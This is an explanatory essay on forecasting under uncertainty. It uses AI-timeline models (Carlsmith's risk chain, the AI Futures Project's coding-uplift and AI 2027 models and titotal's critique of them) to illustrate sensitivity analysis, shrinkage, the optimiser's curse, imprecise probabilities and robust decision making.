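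| | Safe systems much harder to build | Systems seek power and do great damage |
|---|---|---|
| If the idea is true | 70% | 90% |
| If the idea is false | 10% | 40% |
| Overall | 40% | 65% |

The network's overall probabilities for the two steps match Carlsmith's, but multiplying them gives 26%, while the network gives 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 33.5%. The difference does not show an error in Carlsmith, whose 65% already assumes the earlier steps. A reader who judged the two steps separately would have to raise the second to 84% before multiplying them. The network also keeps later revisions consistent. If Thorstad persuades the reader that the idea is false, both steps become less likely, and the chance of both drops to 4%.

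Networks need many probabilities. If each of six yes/no events depends on all the earlier ones, the tables hold 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 probabilities. If no event depends directly on more than two others, 19 are enough. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, uses AI models to extract the structure of a written argument, such as Carlsmith's, and then add the probabilities. Drawing the network doesn't make these probabilities more accurate, and leaving out an arrow still assumes independence.

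In a conditional question tree, the forecaster chooses an event that will be settled fairly soon, then answers the main question twice, once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't. Suppose the main question is whether a company will be able to run 100 million digital workers by the end of 2028, and the earlier event is whether it doubles its chips in 2027. The forecaster might give the doubling a 40% chance, and the main question 50% if the doubling happens and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. If the same forecaster's direct answer was 15%, at least one of the four numbers has to change. The best events are those for which the two answers differ most, since learning the outcome of an event doesn't change the forecast if both answers are the same.

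A tree can also include other routes to the outcome, because each "no" branch has its own probability. In Carlsmith's chain, there is a 13% chance that developers can build the systems but lack strong incentives, and a 31% chance that the incentives exist but safe systems are not much harder to build. If the chance of catastrophe is 2% in the first case and 3% in the second, these branches add 1.2 percentage points to his 5%, which is consistent with the point or two he would have added by intuition.

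## Finding which inputs and assumptions drive the answer

The inputs to an estimate rarely matter equally. Sensitivity analysis varies them to find which ones change the answer most, so critics can see which objections are worth making.

### Varying one input at a time

The simplest method, and according to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) the most common, changes one input and holds the others at their central values. For the digital workforce, the central values are 31.6 trillion tokens a day and 1.39 million tokens per workday, which give 23 million workers. Moving each input across its 90% range gives these results:

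| Input varied | Its range | Workers, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 10 to 100 trillion | 7 to 72 |
| Tokens per workday | 0.24 to 8 million | 4 to 132 |

Varying tokens per workday changes the answer by a factor of 33, and varying tokens per day changes it by a factor of 10. Analysts often draw such results as a tornado diagram, named for its shape, with horizontal bars ordered from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom. The results are easy to interpret because, as *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out, if only one input has changed, that input must be responsible for any change in the answer.

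However, the method misses interactions. *Sensitivity analysis of a galaxy formation model* (2019) describes an interaction as occurring when changing several inputs together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Raising tokens per day to 100 trillion adds 49 million workers to the central estimate, and lowering the workday to 240,000 tokens adds 109 million. Doing both adds 394 million, which is more than the 158 million sum of the separate effects. An extreme example is a lamp that lights only when two switches are both on. If both start off, flipping either one alone does nothing, so a one-at-a-time test would suggest that neither matters.

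Changing one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. If each side of a box represents the range of one input and the centre represents the central estimate, this method reaches only points on straight lines through the centre. These points all lie inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that fills 79% of a square, but with ten it fills only 0.25% of the box (*Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model*, 2025), and the lines cover almost none of the ball.

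### Shares of the spread

The alternative is to vary all the inputs at once, as a Monte Carlo simulation does, and work out how much of the variance in the answer comes from each one. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. To find an input's share, the estimator fixes it at one value, averages the answer over all the others, and repeats this for many values. The share is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance:

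share of X = Var(average answer given X) / Var(answer)

For the digital workforce, the squared half-widths from the hand calculation are 0.25 for tokens per day and 0.58 for tokens per workday, so tokens per workday accounts for about 70% of the spread and tokens per day for about 30%.

These shares add up to 100% without any interaction because the calculation is a subtraction on a logarithmic scale. If the estimator measures the spread in workers instead, tokens per workday alone accounts for 52%, tokens per day alone for 15%, and the interaction between them for the remaining 33%. Analysts call an input's own share its first-order share. Its total share also includes every interaction it takes part in, so the total is 85% for tokens per workday and 48% for tokens per day.

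An input's share also depends on the width of its range, so an overconfident estimator can make an important input look unimportant by giving it too narrow a range. With the wider workday range from the bins, 140,000 to 20 million tokens, the share for tokens per workday rises from 70% to 82%. The standard calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent, as *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2024) notes, so the 70% and 30% would not hold if the errors in the two inputs were linked.

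*Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) suggests that some modellers may also stop at one-at-a-time variation because a full analysis could show that their result is too uncertain to be useful.

### What to measure first

*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) recommends reducing the spread of an answer by reducing the uncertainty in its inputs. Halving the width of the workday range would narrow the estimate from 2.8–186 million workers to about 5–97 million. Halving the tokens-per-day range would narrow it only to about 4–145 million. The workday is also easier to measure, since only OpenAI knows how many tokens its chips can generate.

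Narrowing an estimate's range is useful only if it could change what someone does. The value of information is how much better off a decision-maker expects to be from learning something before deciding.

Suppose an electricity company can spend $10 million on extra capacity now. If it doesn't, and the digital workforce exceeds 100 million, it will lose $50 million. The estimated chance of that is 12%, so the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.12 × 50 = $6 million. This is less than the cost of building, so the company should do nothing. If it could learn the true number first, it would build only in the 12% of cases where it needed the capacity, at an average cost of $1.2 million. Perfect information is therefore worth 6 − 1.2 = $4.8 million.

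Now suppose the loss occurs if the workforce exceeds 2.1 million. The chance of that is 97%, so the company should build immediately. Learning the true number would save it only 3% of $10 million, or $300,000. The range for the workforce is as wide as before, but learning the true number would probably not change the company's decision.

The same calculation works for a single input. With the threshold at 100 million, the company should build whenever the chance of exceeding it is above 20%, because building costs 20% of $50 million. Learning the exact number of tokens in a workday would be worth about $3 million, and learning the exact number of tokens per day only a little over $1 million.

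### A three-parameter model of AI coding

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a model in August 2026 that is small enough to work through by hand. It estimates when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers, which they call coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, and an uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast. The model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. The number of months left is

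d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, d is the number of months the excess takes to double, and U is the uplift at which AI can replace the engineers.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The other values below come from the evidence Lifland and colleagues discuss.

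| Change | Months left | Where the new value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | Kokotajlo's medians |
| u = 4 | 13 | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 |
| u = 1.2 | 33 | Top of the range in a METR study |
| d = 3.5 | 15 | Growth in Anthropic's survey results, after a correction |
| U = 32 | 25 | The group's larger model |

Today's uplift matters most because estimates of it vary so much. METR's study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated how much AI helps them. An uplift of 1.04 would give 44 months, so the answer could range from 13 to 44 months depending on u alone. Measuring today's uplift carefully would probably be more useful than further debate about the other two inputs.

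The final uplift, U, matters least, even though nobody has seen an AI system that could replace a company's engineers. Raising U from 20 to 32 adds only 0.7 of a doubling, and raising it to 100 would add a year. This is one reason the group prefers the uplift model to its earlier method, in which people disagreed widely about the level of ability AI had to reach.

The answer is proportional to the doubling time d, so cutting d by 30% cuts the answer by 30%. Anthropic's surveys put the uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. The excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the later figure was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

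Anyone who trusts the surveys for u should probably also use them for d. Changing u to 4 shortens the estimate by 8 months, and changing d to 3.5 shortens it by 6. Changing both shortens it by 12 months rather than 14, because a shorter doubling time makes less difference when fewer doublings remain. The resulting estimate is 9 months, which would not show up in tests that change one input at a time.

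These were the inputs in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shortened the forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically.

All of these results depend on the assumption that the excess doubles at a constant rate, and changing the three parameters cannot relax it. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 21-month result would fall to 18 months, and if each took 10% longer, it would rise to 25. If engineers still had to do a tenth of the work themselves, they could never work more than ten times faster, so the uplift would never reach 20, an outcome that no value of d can produce.

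Lifland and colleagues call steady exponential growth a reasonable default. Their larger model lets the doubling time shrink as AI approaches full automation, and it excludes the possibility that some work will always be left to humans, which they consider unrealistic. But there isn't yet the data to test the assumption. The two survey figures are not quite comparable, since the first is the median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a different kind of average.

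### When the shape of the curve decides the answer

Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of a model rather than the values put into it. It doesn't appear in the model's ranges. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, gives the example of the financial risk models used before 2008, which left out the scenario of mortgages failing together across the country. Sensitivity analysis also misses such omissions, because it can only vary what is already in the model.

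The AI Futures Project's earlier work shows how much the form can matter. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027. One of the supporting models used METR's time horizon, the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon at 80% reliability was then about 15 minutes. The model extended the trend until the horizon was long enough for a "superhuman coder", which could do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply.

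The model gave about 45% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for n doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes. With the model's median T of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) that this happens whatever the horizon is today.

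Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The table shows how many months it takes to reach that horizon.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 | 34 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 219 | 45 |

On the accelerating curve, making AI's starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the superhuman coder by only 11 months. A Reddit user tried this 15-nanosecond horizon in the group's published code, which also included other curves, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. Varying one input at a time before publication would have shown the same thing. When an input that ought to matter has hardly any effect, some other assumption probably determines the answer.

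titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable parameters, and they fitted the past almost equally well. But one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and they predicted superhuman coders in less than a year, in ten years or never.

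### What the forecasters conceded and what they defend

In its December 2025 *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project accepts that the model's code contained a mistake. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research by a factor that grows from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when superhuman coders arrive. The code calculated the halfway point as the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the excesses over 1 and then add 1 back, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1 = 1.87. Correcting the mistake delayed the median arrival date by nine months.

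Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group also conceded that a widely shared graph did not come from the model, and that it had not fully developed its case for the accelerating curve.

But the group still defends the accelerating curve, and now thinks it should have given that curve more weight. Its main argument is that a system better than humans at every task would have an unlimited time horizon, because METR defines the horizon by comparison with humans. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so progress must at some point be faster than exponential. The group also argues that tasks lasting months depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI system that learns these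 for one long task can use them on longer ones.

titotal doubts both arguments. An amateur following tutorials might manage a week-long job, but a year-long job needs years of experience, and there are far fewer examples of long tasks for AI to learn from. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, this doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun or how strong it is.

The group responds to the nanosecond test by arguing that anyone who lowers today's horizon should also lengthen today's doubling time, because AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier, slower part of the curve. This is a fair defence of the curve, but it means the measured horizon is not an independent input. The forecast depends mainly on the doubling time and the 10% acceleration.

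The 10% is based mostly on judgment. Lifland later estimated how much harder some tasks are than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and comparing weeks with years implied 30%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one parameter in the group's next model could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

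The two sides also disagree about whether such a model is worth having. titotal objects to people basing life decisions on it and recommends plans that would work under many different futures. The group replies that some decisions require a guess anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is guessing how long human lawyers will be in demand, even if they refuse to give a number. Both arguments have force, but the group's argument supports making a forecast, not giving this curve 45%.

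### Testing the form of the model

An estimator can treat the choice of curve as one more uncertain input. Each run of a simulation then picks a curve at random before drawing the parameters, and the sensitivity analysis can compare the choice of curve with the other inputs. In the example above, choosing between the two curves changes the answer by about two years, while doubling today's horizon changes it by only one to five months. The estimator should also report each curve's result separately, because the combined range depends on the probabilities assigned to the curves, which are judgments too.

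Rival models are more informative when they share few assumptions. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast automated coding in three ways, based on time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of AI companies, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. However, the methods differ only in how they estimate the progress that automated coding requires. They share the rest of the model, including how fast progress happens. The same people also chose the parameters. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model.

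Running the model backwards and comparing it with the past can expose errors. When titotal did this, the model implied that AI had slowed research in 2022, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. The forecasters admit that they had not run this check before publishing and that it would have caught their coding mistake. Their next model starts in 2012, so anyone can compare its path with what happened. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because two very different curves can fit the same 11 points. The forecasters also acknowledge that they were lucky that the corrected accelerating curve fitted the past well.

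Publishing a model's code lets critics find out which inputs and assumptions drive its answer. The Reddit user and titotal both relied on the code, and titotal found places where it didn't match the written description. *The practical value of flawed models* used the same code to set the probability of the accelerating curve to roughly zero, because the curve looked suspicious. Someone who has only a graph and a median date can't test an objection this way.

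## How much precision the numbers can bear

Dividing the midpoints of the two digital-worker ranges gives 22,821,773 workers. The hand calculation rounded this to 23 million, but even that is too exact, since the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. False precision means stating a number more exactly, or a range more narrowly, than the evidence allows. Extra digits are the easiest kind to spot and fix. It is harder to say whether people understand some quantities too poorly to give any number at all.

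### The case against numbers

Some statisticians use the word "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number to something and then taking the number seriously because it is a number. Someone might score countries on "AI readiness" by giving each up to five points for talent, for chips and for laws, then adding the points. The totals produce a ranking that newspapers can report, even though nothing shows that a point for talent is worth the same as a point for laws.

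Critics make a similar complaint about probabilities. Unlike a 50% chance of heads, which anyone can test by tossing the coin repeatedly, a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 describes one person's confidence, and putting it through a model can make it look like a measurement. The critics compare such models to a conjurer's hat, which produces a rabbit only if somebody has put one in. This is true of the digital-worker estimate, whose range of 2.8 to 186 million only shows what its input ranges imply together.

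In *Impact assessment culture in the European Union*, Saltelli, Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues (2023) object that officials present contested choices as the output of neutral techniques, and that precise answers help to prove a policy "safe" or "best". In their view no technique is neutral. For example, the way a government counts unemployment can greatly change how much of it there seems to be. They also point out that the European Commission assesses a law's effects when it proposes the law. Parliament and the Council then negotiate changes, but normally nobody revises the assessment, so its figures may describe a different law from the one that passed.

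The most serious objection is that a model can leave out the scenario that matters most, as financial risk models did before 2008. Saltelli and colleagues say that the mathematical models favoured by mainstream economists failed to predict the last recession too.

These are good reasons to distrust a number whose origin nobody has explained, but weaker reasons to give no number. A verbal forecast can omit the same scenario, and its vagueness makes the omission harder to notice. Saltelli and colleagues want governments to keep quantifying but do it better, partly by testing how far results depend on the assumptions.

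### What vagueness costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In their written report, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean favourable odds.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses the story to introduce a test of whether exact probabilities are worth having. Many intelligence officials think they aren't. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". If he is right, rounding forecasts should do no harm, and it might even help, since forecasters tend to be overconfident.

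Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands, moved every forecast to the middle of its band and measured how much the Brier score worsened. With two bands, a forecast of 90% became 75%.

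| Bands | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31% worse | 15% worse | 562% worse |
| Three | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Seven bands in the 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |

A few easy questions push up the 562% average. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times worse. On the median question, rounding to two bands still made the superforecasters' scores 142% worse.

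Rounding hurt superforecasters' accuracy most at the ends of the scale. Using seven equal bands made their scores 86% worse for forecasts below 14% or above 86%, but only 2% worse for forecasts near 50%. The 2015 guidelines do better because their bands at both ends are narrow. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability. Among forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the typical score, as one would expect if many forecasters were overconfident.

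This evidence covers short-term questions with clear answers. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Nobody has shown that a forecaster can tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance for an event in 2060, and most questions in this field are closer to that kind.

People's words and decisions imply numbers even when they don't state any. An analyst who chooses "likely" over "very likely" has placed the event roughly on a scale. The electricity company in the earlier example should build if there is more than a 20% chance that the digital workforce will exceed 100 million. If its managers refuse to estimate that chance and don't build, they are acting as though it were below 20%. If they stated that assumption, a colleague could challenge it.

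*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with national security professionals. Those who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information first. But when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the poorer estimators. Numerical probabilities therefore seem safer for people who receive them than for untrained people who have to estimate them.

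### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, because three good reviews could easily be luck. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, applied the same reasoning to charities in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Some of GiveWell's critics wanted it to recommend whichever charity had the highest estimated benefit per dollar, however rough the estimate.

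Karnofsky's example of a better method comes from BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating website. It gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars and averages them with the real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards a typical value. It pulls most strongly on the estimates with the least evidence.

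Most estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses their uncertainty instead. Let the prior, meaning what one believed beforehand, be a bell curve with midpoint m and standard deviation s. Let the new estimate be x, with an error whose standard deviation is e. The combined estimate is the average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

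GiveWell asked Dario Amodei to write up the mathematics of combining a prior with a new estimate. When a quantity is uncertain by a factor rather than a fixed amount, the same formula works on its logarithm. Suppose someone expects a digital workforce of 10 million, give or take a factor of 10, and then sees a separate calculation that gives 1 billion. If that calculation is also good to a factor of 10, the combined estimate is 100 million, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale. If it is only good to a factor of 100, it gets a quarter of the prior's weight, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way on that scale, to about 25 million.

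Karnofsky applies the formula to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if refused. However unlikely the threat, a large enough number seems to make paying worthwhile. Karnofsky sets the prior for the value of an action at 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and assumes that a claim of size X also has an error of size X. The formula gives X / (X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. An unsupported claim should therefore count for less as it grows past a certain size.

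Many people try to be cautious by multiplying a suspicious estimate by 10% or even 0.01%. Karnofsky objects that such a discount doesn't depend on how weak the estimate is. An estimate of one billion multiplied by 0.01% is still 100,000, while his formula gives about one billionth.

That result depends on the shape of the prior. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the essay, agreed that people should shrink rough estimates but argued that neither a normal nor a lognormal curve is right for the mugging case. If the prior has a heavy tail, very large values are less surprising and the formula shrinks them too much. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the width of the prior matters. He started with an estimate that charities treating a parasitic disease could save a life for $100 and assumed it described the best 5% of them. If cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of 10 across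 the middle 95% of these charities, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If it varies by a factor of 10,000, the figure is about $4,500.

Karnofsky admits that people usually can't quantify the prior for a charity well. He prefers to state his overall intuition openly rather than use a formula that leaves out most of what he knows. Someone who starts from a reference class and adjusts for the evidence has already applied a prior, so shrinking the result towards the same reference class would be a mistake, because it would count that prior twice.

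### The best-looking option

Rough estimates cause more trouble when someone compares many of them and picks the highest, a problem the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called the optimiser's curse. Suppose three projects are equally good, and an analyst's estimate of each is unbiased but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate probably belongs to the project with the luckiest error, so on average it will be 0.85 too high.

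The curse weakens when the projects really do differ, because the best one then wins on merit more often. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give these figures for three projects:

| Gap between true values | Average overestimate of the chosen project | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

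The original 2006 paper gave the overestimate for a gap of 1 as 0.22, less than half the correct figure, because of a simulation error that a consultant noticed.

The more options we compare, the more we tend to overestimate the one that looks best. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average overestimate at about two standard deviations when there are 30 equally good options. For the same reason, someone who reads 30 forecasts of AI's effect on employment and quotes the most dramatic one will probably overstate the effect, even if every forecaster was careful and honest.

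The usual remedy is to shrink every estimate toward the average before choosing, using the group of options as the prior. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a statistics blog, notes that its author reached this remedy, known as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's. Suppose an agency estimates the returns on 20 projects, and the estimates have a variance of 4. It knows from past errors that noise alone would produce a variance of 3. The true returns must then have a variance of about 1, a quarter of the total, so each estimate should keep only a quarter of its distance from the average. A project that looks 4 points better than average is probably about 1 point better. Less noisy estimates shrink less, so a well-studied project can overtake one with a higher original estimate.

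Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) disputes Muehlhauser's description of the Bayesian solution as straightforward. That solution needs a prior and a measure of how noisy the estimates are. An agency with 20 similar projects can calculate both, but a donor comparing a malaria charity with research on human extinction has to guess them. Such a donor may replace one doubtful number with another, but can still be more suspicious of a winner that beat many rivals on rough estimates.

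### A wide range and a doubtful centre

The range of 0.24 to 8 million tokens per workday expresses doubt about a parameter. Once an estimator has turned it into a distribution, though, every probability that follows is exact. The chance that the workforce exceeds 100 million comes out at 12.4%. This exactness is misleading, because the centre of the distribution is also a judgment. Epoch AI's median was 7 million workers, the hand calculation gives 23 million, and thinking speed alone gives 80 million. Keeping the width of the hand calculation's range and moving only its centre gives these results:

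| Median workforce | Chance that it exceeds 100 million |
|---|---|
| 7 million | 2% |
| 23 million | 12% |
| 80 million | 43% |

A single probability can hide this kind of doubt. One person has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair, while another knows only that its chance of heads is somewhere from 5% to 95% and thinks every value in between equally likely. Both should say that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. If the coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the first person should stay close to 50%, but the second should move to about 87%. Estimators can show which position they are in by saying how far they expect the number would move after another week of research.

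The electricity company could give the three centres, 2%, 12% and 43%, equal weight. The average would be 19%, just under the 20% at which building pays. But nothing in the evidence favours equal weights, and slightly different ones would reverse the decision. The company could instead keep all three probabilities, because the evidence does not single out one of them. Philosophers call such a set of probabilities imprecise, and they disagree about whether a rational person could hold one.

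### Whether rational probabilities must be sharp

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody has useful statistics on such bags, so any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. Elga quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that people in such cases should not have exact probabilities. Joyce would represent their opinion by the set of all probability functions that the evidence does not rule out. He thinks imprecise credences (degrees of belief) are "the proper response to unspecific evidence" and not merely a concession to human limits.

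Elga disagrees. He asks the reader to consider two bets on some claim, such as rain tomorrow, offered one immediately after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, so anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. If p is the probability of rain, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10. Bet A is therefore attractive when p is below 60% and bet B when p is above 40%, so every exact probability favours at least one of them. For somebody whose probability of rain is the whole interval from 10% to 80%, the average value of bet A ranges from a $5 loss to a $12.50 gain, and that of bet B from a $7.50 loss to a $10 gain. Neither is clearly good, so it seems reasonable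 to refuse each in turn. But refusing both means giving up a certain $5, which Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do.

Defenders of imprecision need a rule that prevents this, and Elga argues that every candidate fails. One rule is to bet according to the midpoint of the interval, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains is then worth exactly $45, and anyone who rejected an exact probability should find an exact price equally odd. Another rule is to narrow the interval after each choice. Someone who put on a raincoat would then have to become more confident of rain, although choosing a coat is not evidence about the weather. Under a third rule, people must follow through on a plan, so if they refuse bet A they have to accept bet B. But bet B offers the same money whether or not bet A came first, and Elga's imaginary bettor cares only about money.

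Some philosophers accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Isaac Levi, whom Elga discusses, held that such a person may use different probabilities from the set for different decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

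Imprecise probabilities have another drawback for forecasters. The Brier score is strictly proper, so someone who believes an event has a 30% chance gets the best expected score only by saying 30%. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem showing that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for sets of probabilities. A forecaster who reports "2% to 43%" therefore can't have the same incentive to be honest as one who reports a single figure. Sets are easier to revise than to score. The standard method, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, applies Bayes' rule to each member separately. Evidence that doubles the odds would move the three figures for the electricity company from 2%, 12% and 43% to 4%, 22% and 60%.

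The dispute matters most for questions about the distant future. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes two ways people can fail to know the consequences of their actions. Helping someone across a road will change countless later events, but there is no more reason to expect harm than benefit, so the unknown effects cancel out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. Complex cluelessness arises when there are real arguments on both sides that nobody knows how to weigh. For example, saving children's lives may change the size of a population, and people have argued both that this would be good for later generations and that it would be bad. Greaves explores the idea that such cases call for imprecise credences, represented by a set of probabilities. If some probabilities in the set favour an action and others count against it, the set doesn't settle whether to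 take it.

Later writers have extended the argument by pointing out that people are unaware of many ways their actions could affect the future. Some conclude that concern for everyone's welfare can't justify choosing any action over another. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that takes its title from Elga's paper, rejects this conclusion because it depends on imprecise probabilities.

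Elga's argument is strong against the idea that people can avoid choosing by refusing to give a number, but it is much less help in finding that number. He allows that the same evidence may permit several exact probabilities, so 2%, 12% and 43% could all be reasonable for different people. A company that has to choose can start by checking whether the three probabilities lead to different decisions, and whether another plan would work well under all three.

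### Plans that work across many futures

Robust decision making, the method that Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed, starts with the plan instead of the probabilities. It has five steps:

1. List the plans under consideration.
2. Choose many sets of parameter values, each describing a possible future, without giving them probabilities.
3. Run the model for every plan in every future.
4. Look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
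5. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and run everything again.

Analysts often judge a plan by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best plan for that future. The electricity company could make nine futures by combining low, middle and high values for tokens per day and for tokens per workday. The workforce exceeds 100 million in only two of them, which have the shortest workday, 240,000 tokens, and a middle or high supply of tokens. Doing nothing fails only in those two futures. This suggests a third plan of paying $2 million now to reserve a site and a grid connection, then building for $12 million if the workforce grows.

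| Plan | Cost if the workforce stays under 100 million | Cost if it exceeds 100 million | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | $50 million | $40 million |
| Build now | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Reserve a site | $2 million | $14 million | $4 million |

Reserving a site is not the best plan in any one future, but it is always close to the best. It also has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of exceeding 100 million is between about 5% and 67%, a range that includes two of the company's three figures. Even if the true chance is 2%, reserving the site costs only about $1.2 million more on average than doing nothing.

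In 2010, Lempert and David Groves, a RAND colleague, published a real application that tested the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in part of Southern California, against many combinations of climate and other conditions. The plan led to high costs when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. Letting the agency adapt the plan over time removed 72% of the high-cost outcomes. A version that sped up water recycling and groundwater storage, and added efficiency measures and storm-water capture if shortages threatened, removed more than 80%.

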